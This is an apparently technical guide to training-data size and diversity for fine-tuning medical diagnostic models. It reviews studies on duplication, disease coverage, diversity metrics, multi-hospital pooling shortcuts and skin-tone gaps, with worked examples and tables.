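The two 10% sets had the same number of distinct notes, so comparing their results shows the effect of repetition. Duplicating the notes added 0.039 to diagnostic accuracy and 0.386 to the share of uncertain notes that the model recognised. Replacing the duplicates with new notes, while keeping the number of training steps the same, added at least 0.05 to accuracy but only 0.06 to 0.13 to the share of uncertain notes recognised. Explanations followed the same pattern as diagnoses, with a small gain from repetition (0.541 to 0.586).

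The uncertainty score counts only how many of the truly uncertain notes the model flagged, and ignores false alarms. Half the notes were uncertain, and a model that flagged half the notes at random would score about 0.50. The duplicated training may therefore have taught the model little more than to answer "uncertain" about half the time. This makes it harder to conclude that repetition teaches a model to recognise uncertainty while distinct cases teach it to diagnose, although that would fit the idea that a decision rule takes fewer cases to learn than the features of a disease.

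The fully trained models did learn more than that. The best one recognised 65.8% of uncertain notes with an F1 of 0.709, which implies that about 77% of its "uncertain" labels were correct. The same calculation for the duplicated set would show whether models learned real judgement from repeated cases.

Training length may also have affected the diagnostic results. The model trained on the small set without duplicates got a tenth of the training steps, and Zhou and colleagues did not tune the settings for each size, so its training may have stopped too early. The model trained on duplicates went through each note about 100 times and may have overfitted. If so, its score of 0.278 is lower than a model could have achieved with 1,700 notes, and the comparison exaggerates the value of new notes. Stopping each run at its best validation score would address both problems.

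The researchers removed notes at random within each disease, so even the 10% set covered all 12 diseases, with an average of about 140 notes each. The experiment therefore tested the effect of training on fewer patients with each disease, but not on fewer diseases. A hospital that collected a tenth as many cases would probably also have no cases of some rare diseases, and its model's accuracy could fall further.

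#### The plateau at 90%

Zhou and colleagues concluded that performance levelled off once the training data provided enough coverage, for example at 90% of the training set. Going from 90% to 100% adds only about 1,700 notes, an 11% increase, or about 0.15 of a doubling.

As the training set grew from 10% to 100% of the notes, accuracy rose by at least 9 points over 3.3 doublings, or about 2.8 points per doubling. At that rate, the last tenth of the notes would add 0.4 points. With 4,874 test notes, the interval is about 1.3 points either way, so a curve still climbing at its average rate would look flat over that final step. Comparing 50% with 100% of the notes would be a much better test because the expected gain would be 2.8 points.

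#### Six diseases with no training notes

The researchers also tested ConfiDx on 409 notes about six diseases that they had left out of training. Accuracy ranged from 0.263 to 0.294 across the four models, which was 6 to 9 percentage points higher than before fine-tuning, or 28% to 42% in relative terms. On the 12 diseases in the training set, accuracy rose by at least 13 points. Perhaps half of the improvement on those 12 diseases therefore did not depend on training on them, although the two groups of diseases may also differ in difficulty.

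The paper's 95% intervals for these scores extend less than 0.01 either way, which seems too narrow. The usual formula gives about 0.04 either way for 409 notes.

On the unseen diseases, the fine-tuned models recognised uncertainty about as well as chance. Their average recall for uncertain notes was 0.471, up from 0.046 before fine-tuning, and their F1 was 0.497. Half of the notes on these diseases were uncertain, so a coin toss would score about 0.50 on both measures. Recall was so low before fine-tuning because the models almost never called a note uncertain.

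### More diseases or more cases of each

The other way to separate size from variety is to fix the number of cases and divide them among more or fewer diseases. The clearest experiments of this kind used everyday photographs. Most trained a model on one set of categories, then measured how well it learned new categories from a few images of each.

*Self-Supervised Prototypical Transfer Learning for Few-Shot Classification* (2020) compares two ways of shrinking a training set that had 600 images per category. The researchers either removed whole categories or removed the same total number of images at random from across all categories. Removing images from every category lowered accuracy, and a conventionally trained model also did much worse when it had fewer categories. A developer could use the same design with diseases as the categories, as long as each disease had enough cases.

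Spreading the images over too many categories also hurts performance. In *Impact of base dataset design on few-shot image classification* (2020), the researchers fixed the total at 3,840 or 38,400 images and varied the number of categories. Performance fell when there were too few categories and when there were too few images in each. The best balance usually had far fewer images per category than standard collections do. For telling bird species apart, the best balance had even more categories, with very few images in each, which the paper attributes to how alike the species look. Many diseases also look alike, but applying this result to diagnosis is only an analogy.

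Other results show smaller effects or none. *Scaling Laws for the Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-trained Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that, with the amount of data fixed, adding categories helped on ImageNet up to about 200 categories but little beyond that. On collections of fungi and handwritten characters, adding categories made no difference on average. The paper suggests that extra categories help more when they come from a broad range of subjects than from one specialised field. A set of diagnoses within one specialty is more like the fungi collection than like ImageNet.

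*On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) varied the data used to build the base model while keeping the total at 300,000 images. Fine-tuned models were equally robust, meaning their accuracy held up equally well on unfamiliar kinds of images, whether the data had four times as many categories or four times as many images per category.

These experiments don't establish how best to divide 1,000 patient cases among diseases. They tested how well a model learned new categories or handled unfamiliar images, whereas a diagnostic model mostly has to recognise the diseases it was trained on. An image classifier cannot identify a disease that was missing from its training set, so leaving out a disease does more harm in diagnosis than leaving out a bird species did in these studies. The experiments do show that it is wasteful to collect many examples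 of very few categories or very few examples of many, and a developer should try at least three divisions of the same total.

### Measuring diversity

The simplest measure of diversity is the number of diseases in the training set, but it ignores how unevenly the cases are spread. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species. Their solution is an effective number, which for diseases is

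effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of cases with disease i. Twelve equally common diseases have an effective number of 12. If one disease makes up 90% of the cases and the other 11 share the rest equally, the effective number is only 1.8.

The number of diseases also doesn't capture variety within a disease. To measure that, a developer can use a neural network to convert each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for cases the network treats as similar. The average distance or similarity between all pairs of embeddings then measures diversity.

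However, two sets with nearly the same average similarity can differ greatly in variety. Suppose one set of 100 cases has two groups of 50 near-identical patients, with similarity 1 within a group and 0 between groups. In another set, all the patients differ, and every pair has a similarity of 0.5. The average similarity is about 0.5 in both sets, even though the first contains only two kinds of patient.

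The Vendi score distinguishes them by extending the ecologists' formula to similarities. The developer calculates the similarity of every pair of cases, arranges the results in a square table and divides every entry by the number of cases. The eigenvalues of this table, written λᵢ, add up to 1 and show how many independent patterns the cases fall into. The score is

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

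The score is 1 if all the cases are identical, and 100 if there are 100 cases with nothing in common. The set with two groups scores 2, and the set in which every pair has a similarity of 0.5 scores about 19. Copying every case ten times leaves the score unchanged, so the duplicates in the ConfiDx experiment would correctly add nothing to it.

The result still depends heavily on which features the developer compares. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, calculated Vendi scores for the same collection of chest X-rays in three ways. The score was 3.0 using raw pixel values, 5.2 using features from the image network InceptionV3, and 28.5 using the directions of edges in the image. The part of the collection that scored as most varied also changed with the features used.

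### Diversity scores and accuracy

Sourget and colleagues tested whether these measures predict accuracy. They trained networks to detect a collapsed lung on five versions of a Spanish hospital's X-ray collection: the full training set, only images of men, only images of women, and only images from each of the hospital's two makes of scanner. The networks started from random weights, so the results may not apply to fine-tuning. In the table, a higher Vendi score means more variety. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the training images with a reference set, here the test images, and a lower value means a closer match.

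| Training set | Images | Collapsed lungs | Vendi score (InceptionV3) | FID | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 43,625 | 196 | 5.07 | 2.86 | 0.813 |
| All | 86,460 | 306 | 5.24 | 0.57 | 0.796 |
| Women | 42,823 | 110 | 5.19 | 2.81 | 0.762 |
| Philips scanner | 43,047 | 270 | 6.07 | 9.82 | 0.652 |
| Imaging Dynamics scanner | 43,413 | 36 | 3.96 | 13.17 | 0.546 |

The Philips images had the highest Vendi score but the second-lowest AUROC. FID was the only measure of variety in the images or patient details that had a rank correlation with AUROC above 0.4. The rankings in the table give a correlation of 0.7 for FID. The number of collapsed lungs has a correlation of 0.5, which is higher than that of any Vendi score.

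FID has an advantage because it measures how closely the training images match the test images, and a training set can match the test set well without being especially varied. FID is still useful to a developer, who could use an unlabelled sample of X-rays from the clinic as the reference.

The highest correlation, 0.8, was for the variety of meaning in the radiologists' reports. But all five training sets scored 0.52 on that measure when rounded to two decimal places, so their ranking depended on tiny differences. With only five sets, a correlation of 0.8 could easily be chance. The two rankings would have to match perfectly for the correlation to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

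The experiment also didn't hold the number of positive cases fixed. The men's and women's training sets had almost the same number of images, but the men's set had 78% more collapsed lungs. The model trained on men did better even when tested on women, with an AUROC of 0.812 against 0.771 for the model trained on women, and the extra positive cases are a likely reason. Philips images were far more likely to show a collapsed lung, so a model trained on both scanners could raise its overall score partly by recognising the scanner. Its AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.636 when it was tested on Philips images alone.

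Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, controlled training-set size much better, but used general instructions instead of medical text. From a pool of 117,000 examples, they built fine-tuning sets of 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 and varied only the diversity. A language model compared each fine-tuned model's answers with those of a model trained on 10,000 randomly chosen examples, and a score of 50 meant a tie.

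The effect depended on what varied. The table shows the change in score from the least to the most varied sets, calculated from lines the researchers fitted to their results.

| What varied | 10,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Topics of the instructions | +2.4 | +1.5 |
| Vocabulary of the instructions | −5.5 | −1.8 |
| Vocabulary of the responses | +5.4 | +10.1 |

Covering more topics helped, though less in the larger sets. Varying the wording of the responses helped most, but doing the same with the instructions made the models worse. Longer responses were also associated with higher scores, but varied vocabulary still helped when Li and colleagues kept the responses to about the same length. The same language model wrote the training responses and judged the results, so models may have scored higher partly by imitating its style.

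If this carries over to diagnosis, varied diagnoses and explanations should help more than the same few diagnoses attached to differently worded notes. None of these studies tested that directly. Until one does, a diversity score is best used to check a dataset for problems such as near-duplicates, and is a poor basis for predicting accuracy.

### Choosing medical questions for diversity

A more direct test compares a model trained on cases selected for diversity with one trained on the same number of randomly selected cases. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, using 23,493 medical multiple-choice questions, each with a worked answer written by the language model DeepSeek-R1. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on small selections of these questions and averaged its accuracy over ten medical benchmarks.

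One selection method grouped the worked answers by their embeddings and took the most central example from each group. The researchers' own method, TEMP, selected examples for both diversity and difficulty.

| Questions selected | Random | Diverse embeddings | TEMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 54.4% | 54.0% | 55.9% |
| 500 | 55.1% | 54.3% | 56.5% |
| 750 | 55.2% | 55.0% | 57.3% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 55.7% | 57.7% |
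| 2,000 | 55.7% | 56.0% | 58.0% |

Choosing questions for diverse embeddings made no useful difference in practice. It was slightly worse than random selection with up to 750 questions and slightly better with 1,000 or more. With another model, Llama 3.1 8B, it was still slightly worse at 1,000 questions, scoring 54.2% against 54.7% for random selection.

This may be partly because the pool's creators had already removed duplicates and questions that two general models could answer, so even a random selection was fairly varied and difficult. Random selection from ordinary hospital records, where one disease can fill most of the sample, would be easier to improve on. Jin and colleagues also argue that embeddings of long worked answers mostly reflect length and writing style rather than medical content.

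TEMP did better by grouping questions according to how they affect training. It works in four steps:

1. Add random noise to the model's weights and measure the error on the first 100 pieces of each worked answer. Discard the questions with low errors, which are probably easy.
2. Take more questions from the sources that remain hardest.
3. Create several altered copies of the model, each pushed further in the direction that fine-tuning moves the weights. Group questions whose errors change in a similar way from copy to copy.
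4. From each group, take the four questions whose errors rise most.

The third step, like Je and Raffel's forecasting method, is based on the idea that examples that change the weights in the same direction teach the model much the same thing. The researchers then removed the steps one after another. Removing the fourth step lowered accuracy at 1,000 questions from 57.7% to 56.5%, and also removing the grouping lowered it to 55.3%. Diversity therefore added about 1.2 points in this test, roughly as much as either picking the most sensitive questions or filtering out easy ones.

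By this measure, 250 well-chosen questions were as good as 2,000 random ones (55.9% against 55.7%). This saves training time but not labelling, because TEMP needs a worked answer for every question in the pool. In the medical experiments, it also used a model that the researchers had already fine-tuned on the entire pool. A developer who has yet to label any cases can't use TEMP to decide which to label first.

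A selection of training questions that suits one model may also fail with another. After fine-tuning on 1,000 questions that a language model had picked for difficulty and diversity, Qwen scored 56.6%, which was higher than with randomly selected questions, but Llama scored 53.1%, which was lower. Most of Llama's shortfall came from a single benchmark, where its score fell to 32%.

### Broad categories and exact diagnoses

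Average scores can hide gaps in what a model has learned, because it may do well on a branch of medicine overall while missing particular diseases within it. *H-DDx* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a scoring method that can reveal these gaps using ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, which arranges diagnoses in a tree. For example, bronchiectasis (permanently widened airways) is a category in the section on chronic diseases of the lower airways, which is part of the chapter on respiratory diseases.

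The method adds the section and chapter to every diagnosis before comparing the model's list with the correct one. If the answer is bronchiectasis and the model suggests only bronchitis, the two diagnoses share a section and chapter, so two of the three entries match and the F1 is 0.67. If the model suggests only migraine, nothing matches and the F1 is 0.

Lim and colleagues tested 22 language models on 730 synthetic patients with 49 diseases, asking each model for five possible diagnoses. Two of the models were medically fine-tuned versions of general models that were also tested.

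| Model | Right diagnosis among the five | Hierarchical F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.5% | 0.319 |
| MediPhi, its medical version | 66.6% | 0.353 |
| Gemma3-27B | 74.6% | 0.323 |
| MedGemma-27B, its medical version | 76.5% | 0.331 |

Medical fine-tuning clearly helped MediPhi choose diagnoses from the right area of medicine. Its hierarchical F1 was the second-highest among the 22 models, although it ranked 20th for including the right diagnosis. With 730 patients, its 1.1-point gain in finding the exact disease could easily be due to chance. MedGemma gained less in hierarchical F1, so the benefit of medical training data varied between models.

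The researchers suggest that medical training data cover broad categories well but contain few examples of rare and specific diagnoses. That is plausible, but they did not examine the training data. All 22 models did worse at finer levels of the tree, with scores of about 0.6 for the chapter, 0.4 for the section, 0.3 for the category and 0.1 to 0.2 for the most detailed level. Part of that drop occurs because choosing among hundreds of diseases is harder than choosing among about 20 chapters, regardless of what the training data cover.

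The hierarchical score is also an imperfect measure of clinical value. For one woman with bronchiectasis, GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis and scored 0.21, while MediPhi missed it and scored 0.57 because its other suggestions were closer to the reference list. A doctor might well prefer GPT-4o's list. The score is most useful alongside ordinary accuracy, to show where training cases are missing. If a model usually finds the right section but confuses two diseases within it, the developer should look for more cases of those two diseases.

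### Building a coverage table

A coverage table shows which combinations of disease and presentation a training set contains. It takes little more than a spreadsheet and some of a clinician's time:

1. List the diseases that the clinic sees, using its own records from the past year or two. A list taken from the training set would leave out exactly the diseases that are missing.
2. Group different names for the same disease under one ICD-10 category. Software can do most of this. In a test by Lim and colleagues, a language model that chose from 15 candidate codes matched clinicians on 93% of 101 diagnoses, but a clinician should check the rest.
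3. Ask a clinician to define a few presentations that change what the model sees. For text, these could follow the diagnostic criteria, such as whether the decisive test result is in the note.
4. Count the distinct patients in the training set for each combination.
5. Estimate from the clinic's records what share of future patients each combination will account for.

Which presentations of disease matter depends on the type of data. A radiology resident whom Sourget and colleagues interviewed thought that severity mattered little on chest X-rays, which often can't show small differences, but would matter more on CT. The resident also considered patients with several diseases at once an important group to test.

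The following table is an invented example for a clinic with four diseases and a training set of 800 patients. Each cell gives the number of training patients, then the expected share of future patients.

| Disease | Typical | Early or mild | Atypical | With another disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 303 (28%) | 42 (9%) | 6 (4%) | 30 (9%) |
| Heart failure | 250 (20%) | 35 (6%) | 4 (2%) | 60 (10%) |
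| Pulmonary embolism | 45 (3%) | 3 (2%) | 0 (2%) | 8 (2%) |
| Tuberculosis | 12 (1%) | 0 (1%) | 0 (0.5%) | 2 (0.5%) |

A list of the diseases in the training set would not reveal its gaps, because every disease is included. The three empty cells account for 3.5% of future patients, and all cells with fewer than ten training patients, including the empty ones, account for 14%. The largest gap is in atypical pneumonia. A random sample of 800 patients would be expected to include 32 such cases, but this training set has six.

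The table should stay small enough to fill. Forty-nine diseases with four presentations each would make 196 cells, or about four patients per cell in a training set of 800. With so few patients per cell, the developer can group the less important diseases by ICD-10 section and keep a separate row for each disease that is dangerous to miss.

A table shows only the kinds of variety that someone thought to list. To look for others, the developer can compute embeddings for a few hundred recent, unlabelled patients and find those least similar to any training case. A clinician can then check whether these patients share a presentation that needs its own column, or stand out only because of poor scans or badly formatted notes.

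Before searching for many more rare cases, the developer can test whether adding them improves accuracy more than adding random cases. The developer fine-tunes one copy of the base model on the current training set plus 100 patients from the cells with the fewest patients, and another copy on the same set plus 100 random patients. Both copies train for the same number of steps and are tested on the same patients. The test set needs enough patients from the sparse cells to show a difference, so the developer may have to set some aside before training.

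## Adding cases from other hospitals, scanners and patient groups

A training set can fill every cell of a coverage table and still come entirely from one hospital. The accuracy of a model fine-tuned on it may plateau on that hospital's test set but be much lower on patients from elsewhere. A learning curve measured on that test set won't show the drop, because the test images share the scanner- and clinic-specific features of the training images.

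Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed six studies that tested CT and MRI models on both internal and external data. The median fall in AUROC on external data was about 0.03, but specificity sometimes fell much further. When one model for detecting neck fractures was tested on a new group of older patients, its sensitivity stayed at about 85% but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. False alarms therefore rose from 6 to 30 per 100 patients without a fracture. The paper also cites an earlier review of 86 algorithms, in which 81% were less accurate on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUROC.

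### What differs between hospitals

Hospitals differ in how common each disease is. Across four public chest X-ray collections, the share of images labelled with fluid around the lungs ranged from 6% to 40%, and the share labelled with pneumonia ranged from 1.3% to 6.8% (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, *When More is Less*, 2023).

Equipment leaves marks in X-ray images that a network can detect easily. Compton and colleagues trained networks to identify which of the four collections an X-ray came from. Given only an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of the image, the networks were right 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

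In pathology, laboratories stain tissue differently and scan it on different devices. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten foundation models and found that their robustness to these differences varied widely. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study of identical slides scanned on several devices. AUROC stayed largely stable, but calibration (how well the predicted probabilities match the real frequency of disease) changed with the scanner, so a hospital that used one fixed threshold could get different diagnoses from the same tissue. The model chosen for fine-tuning may already have this problem. According to *HERO* (2026), if a base model's features contain information about the centre, scanner or stain, every model built on them will contain it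 too.

Recording habits can differ between patient groups as well as between hospitals. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) found that, among skin photographs of the same disease, the odds of a redness label were 0.17 times as high for dark skin as for light skin. A model trained on those labels could learn to overlook redness on dark skin. It is unclear whether the annotators missed redness or it was less visible, because a check against written captions covered only 109 images and was inconclusive.

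### How pooling makes the hospital a clue

Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 chest X-rays, and pneumonia is ten times as common at hospital A as at hospital B. A model that identifies the hospital but uses no information about the lungs could give every image from A a score of 0.20 and every image from B a score of 0.02.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
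| With pneumonia | 200 (20%) | 20 (2%) | 220 (11%) |
| AUROC of the model that recognises only the hospital | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Within either hospital, this model is guessing. On the pooled test set it reaches 0.73, because 91% of the pneumonia cases come from A.

A real model would combine this clue with the appearance of the lungs. Suppose a faint shadow appears in 40% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. At A, 80 patients with pneumonia and 80 without have the shadow, so a patient with the shadow has a 50% chance of pneumonia. At B, the numbers are 8 and 98, so the chance is about 8%. If the developer sets the threshold at 30%, the model flags every patient with the shadow at A but nobody at B, so it misses all 20 pneumonia cases there, including the 8 with the shadow.

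Those probabilities are correct for the two hospitals, so training reinforces the shortcut. They would be wrong at a third hospital with B's make of scanner and patients like A's, where the model would give patients with the shadow an 8% chance of pneumonia when the true figure was 50%.

### Pooling chest X-ray collections

Compton and colleagues measured how often adding data from a second hospital harms performance. They fine-tuned a network that had been trained on everyday photographs, using either one or two image collections, for nine yes-or-no labels such as pneumonia. The four collections had between 100,000 and 243,000 images each. Covering every ordered pair of collections for each label took 108 comparisons.

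They tested each model on both hospitals and divided the test patients into four groups: those with and without the disease at each hospital. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in the group where the model did worst. Adding the second hospital's images to the training set lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included patients from that hospital. When the researchers cut the pooled set to the size of the single-hospital set, the share rose to 51%, so some of the benefit of pooling came from having more images.

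In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for patients whom the hospital clue would classify correctly and fell for the others, which is consistent with models using the shortcut. Adding data from a second hospital nearly always helped models detect an enlarged heart but often made them worse at detecting pneumonia, which is harder to see. For most diseases, the results were worse when the disease was rarer at the added hospital than at the original one.

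Part of this harm may come from the threshold for classifying an image as positive. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was 0.16, so the models probably missed most pneumonia cases in at least one hospital. Adding a hospital where the disease is rare makes a model classify fewer images as positive everywhere, which can lower worst-group accuracy even if the model has not learned a shortcut. Setting a separate threshold for each hospital might recover some of the lost accuracy without any new cases.

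The choice of measure also explains an apparent conflict with earlier work. Compton and colleagues discuss Zech and colleagues (2018), who found that training on two hospitals improved average accuracy and AUROC on a combined test set. As the worked example shows, AUROC on a combined test set can rise even if the model has only learned to tell the hospitals apart.

One remedy is to balance the hospitals by removing healthy patients from the one where the disease is rarer. In the example, the developer would keep all 20 pneumonia cases from B but only 80 of its 980 healthy patients. Compton and colleagues found that balancing improved 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had done harm, but the balanced model beat a model trained on one hospital in only 33 of those 45. Balancing also lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of the 61 cases where pooling had not done harm, probably because it removed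 so many images.

### Choosing a hospital to add

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) followed up this work by asking how to choose a hospital before training on its data. They predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 US hospitals, with 1,500 training stays and 400 test stays from each. The effect of adding another hospital's data ranged from a small loss in AUROC to a gain of 0.08, depending on the pair of hospitals.

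Their method measures how easily a simple classifier can tell two hospitals' patients apart. The developer trains a logistic regression model to recognise which hospital a record came from, then averages the probability it gives that the candidate hospital's records came from that hospital. An average near 0.5 means the two hospitals have similar records, and one near 1 means their records are very different. The score worked about as well without the outcome labels, so a developer could calculate it before paying to have the new cases labelled. Differences in age, sex and race between hospitals did not significantly predict the change in AUROC.

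For one hospital, training on its own data gave an AUROC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised this to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Adding the same amount of data drawn from all the hospitals left it at 0.842.

These differences are small. At most of the hospitals 5% to 10% of patients died, so 400 test stays would include only 20 to 40 deaths, and chance could easily move AUROC by more than 0.02. The score was also only weakly correlated (−0.30) with the change in AUROC when a model moved between hospitals, so it is reasonable for ranking candidates but predicts poorly how much any one of them will add. The models were small and trained from scratch on tables of measurements. The neural network among them improved slightly at one hospital even with the three least similar sites, so a fine-tuned foundation model might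 tolerate dissimilar data better.

### Three hospitals instead of one

Shen and colleagues were trying to improve results at a hospital that already supplied training data. The evidence is more favourable to varied training cases when a model will be used at hospitals that supplied no data.

Duroux, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable machine learning models for rapid antimicrobial resistance prediction*, used data from four Swiss laboratories to predict whether a patient's bacteria would resist a given antibiotic. Their model reads a mass spectrum, a profile of the masses of molecules in the sample, and could give an answer a day or two before the usual laboratory test. They measured the model's performance by AUPRC, the area under a curve of precision against sensitivity. A perfect model scores 1, while random guessing scores the proportion of samples that are resistant, which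 was 0.15 to 0.25 in this study.

Models trained and tested at the same hospital had an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) between 0.62 and 0.84. At every other hospital, their AUPRC was below 0.45. Training on data from three hospitals instead of one raised AUPRC at the unseen fourth hospital by an average of 11%, which appears to mean 0.11 on the scale from 0 to 1.

The three-hospital models had more data as well as more varied data, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from variety. A better encoding of the spectra, learned by filling in masked parts of them, produced about as much gain without labels from another hospital.

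Pooling did not always help hospitals that were already in the training set. With the better encoding, a model trained only on the test hospital's data could beat one trained on data from that hospital and two others. All four laboratories are in northern Switzerland, so the results may not apply to more distant hospitals.

Suleman and colleagues likewise noticed smaller losses in studies that trained on several centres, but this is only suggestive, because there were six studies, each on a different task. The lung nodule collection in Obreja and colleagues' study came from 33 sites, which may also have reduced the losses there.

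### Adding patients with darker skin

Skin-disease models have mostly learned from photographs of light skin. The meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* reports that their AUROC is 0.07 lower on darker skin. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) tested whether a few hundred varied images could close such a gap.

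They collected 656 photographs of growths that Stanford clinics had biopsied, with 208 on light skin, 207 on dark skin and the rest in between. They matched the light and dark groups by diagnosis, age and sex as closely as they could. Then they fine-tuned two existing models on 60% of the images to tell malignant growths from benign ones, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

| Model | AUROC before, light skin | Before, dark skin | After, light skin | After, dark skin |
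|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The gap disappeared in both models. But the study did not include a comparison with the same number of new images of light skin only, so it is hard to say how much the variety of skin tones mattered. DeepDerm also improved by 0.11 on light skin, which suggests that both groups benefited from something else in the new data, such as uncommon diseases, a different kind of photograph or more reliable labels. All 20 splits drew on the same 48 malignant growths on dark skin, so the result is less certain than the number of splits suggests.

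Added images of dark skin need careful labeling. When three dermatologists judged common diseases from photographs alone, their majority vote identified 93% of malignant growths on light skin but only 62% on dark skin. Using those votes as training labels would have taught a model to miss cancers on dark skin.

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) reused Daneshjou and colleagues' images in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* and argued that the mix of diseases matters more than skin tone. They froze four image models and trained a simple classifier on each one's features. Balanced accuracy differed by 0.10 to 0.18 between the best and worst skin-tone groups, but the worst group was the lightest for one model and the darkest for another. A model fine-tuned on skin cancers scored 0.62 on familiar kinds of growth but only 0.21 on a collection dominated by rashes, infections and other conditions,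 where guessing would score about 0.14.

The drop of 0.41 can't be compared fairly with the skin-tone gap, because the first comparison had two possible answers and the second had seven or eight. The photographs also changed along with the diseases, from magnified images of single growths to ordinary snapshots. Some skin-tone gap would appear by chance even if tone made no difference, because each tone group had only 55 to 77 test images and the gap between the best and worst groups can never be negative.

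Better evidence about the mix of diseases comes from Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*. They tested a model, trained on 41,290 skin cases, on new patients from 22 California clinics. Its errors were associated with certain groups of diseases and not with age, sex or skin type, although only 63 patients were recorded as having dark skin. The researchers then tried several ways of adapting the model, using at most a fifth of the local cases. The table shows how often the right diagnosis was among the model's first three on the remaining cases.

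| Adaptation | Photographs by clinicians | Photographs by patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Recalibrated scores, no retraining | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Retrained with random local cases | 74.2% | 77.1% |
| Retrained with local cases chosen mainly from under-represented diseases | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| The same chosen cases, training only the last layer | 84.8% | 83.4% |

On clinicians' photographs, the chosen cases added 11 points, compared with fewer than 2 for the random ones. Their advantage over random cases was only 3 points on patients' photographs, where the intervals overlap heavily. Recalibration did at least as well as retraining on random local cases in both columns, even though it needed only enough local data to estimate how the mix of diseases had changed.

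These studies support adding patients from under-represented groups whose diseases are also missing from the training set. None shows how accuracy changes when only skin tone varies and the number of cases stays fixed.

### Fine-tuning on the target device

A clinic with a new scanner could fine-tune the model on its own images instead of pooling data. Gao and colleagues tried this with their fetal head model, whose average error rose from 2.3 mm on hospital scans to 16.1 mm on images from the handheld probe. They fine-tuned it on up to 27 local images and tested it on 18 patients, using the hospital's measurement from the same day as the reference. They prepared the images more simply in this experiment, so the model's average error before fine-tuning was 17.06 mm rather than 16.1 mm.

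| Local images | Average error | Errors above 40 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.06 mm | 5.6% |
| 2 | 18.38 mm | 10.0% |
| 4 | 17.94 mm | 7.8% |
| 8 | 16.93 mm | 6.7% |
| 16 | 15.69 mm | 4.4% |
| 27 | 16.00 mm | 3.3% |

The average error did not fall below the unmodified model's until fine-tuning used eight images. None of the improvements was statistically significant, but with only 18 patients the study could not reliably detect an improvement smaller than about 3 mm, and the largest it found was less than half that. Fine-tuning on two images increased the error, but the increase was statistically significant only when error was measured against outlines that the researchers had traced on the handheld images. By that measure, the error rose from 9.5 to 11.8 mm.

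The model also had limited room to improve. It was learning to copy traced outlines that differed from the hospital's measurements by 10.4 mm on average, so even a perfect copy would have reduced its 17 mm error by only about 6.6 mm.

Two easier changes had larger effects. Keeping the proportions of the probe's tall images, instead of squashing them into the network's wide input shape, reduced the error from 49 mm to about 16 mm. The model also drew the head consistently smaller than the sonographer did on the same image. Adding the same constant to every measurement cut that disagreement from 8.1 to 3.5 mm with no retraining, though it did not bring the results closer to the hospital's.

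### Deciding what to add

A developer can work through the decision in this order:

1. **Test by site.** Score the current model separately for each hospital, scanner and patient group, and report sensitivity and specificity as well as AUROC. Include at least one hospital that supplied no training cases, as Zhou and colleagues did for ConfiDx. A single pooled score can hide the shortcut.
2. **Try the cheap repairs.** Check how the software resizes and crops the new site's images, then adjust the threshold or recalibrate the scores on a small local sample. Keep those patients out of the final test set.
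3. **Pick a site to add.** If the model will serve only its home hospital, start with sites whose patients and images look similar. If it will go to hospitals that can't supply training cases, choose sites that differ from one another. In both cases, look for the diseases that the training set lacks.
4. **Compare at equal size.** Train the models below with the same tuning effort and test them on the same patients.
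5. **Look for the shortcut.** Check whether sensitivity has fallen at the hospital where the disease is rare, or specificity at the one where it is common. If so, try separate thresholds and then balancing.

| Training set | Home cases | New-site cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home only | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Mixed, same size | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Home only, larger | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Mixed, larger | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |

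Comparing the two sets of 800 shows whether variety helps when the number of cases is fixed, and comparing the two sets of 1,200 shows where the next 400 cases should come from. The answer may differ between test sites. If the larger mixed set loses 1 point of accuracy at the home hospital and gains 6 at an unseen one, it is the better choice only if the model will be used outside the home hospital.

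A single pooled model suits hospitals with few labelled cases of their own, since training on a handful of local images can make a model worse. A hospital with several hundred cases can fine-tune its own copy, perhaps starting with the last layer, but should use that copy only if it beats the pooled model on local patients kept out of training. Either model needs retesting periodically and whenever the hospital changes its equipment. At the largest hospital in Duroux and colleagues' study, AUPRC on samples from 2016 to 2018 was 0.10 to 0.21 lower when the training data came from a different year.

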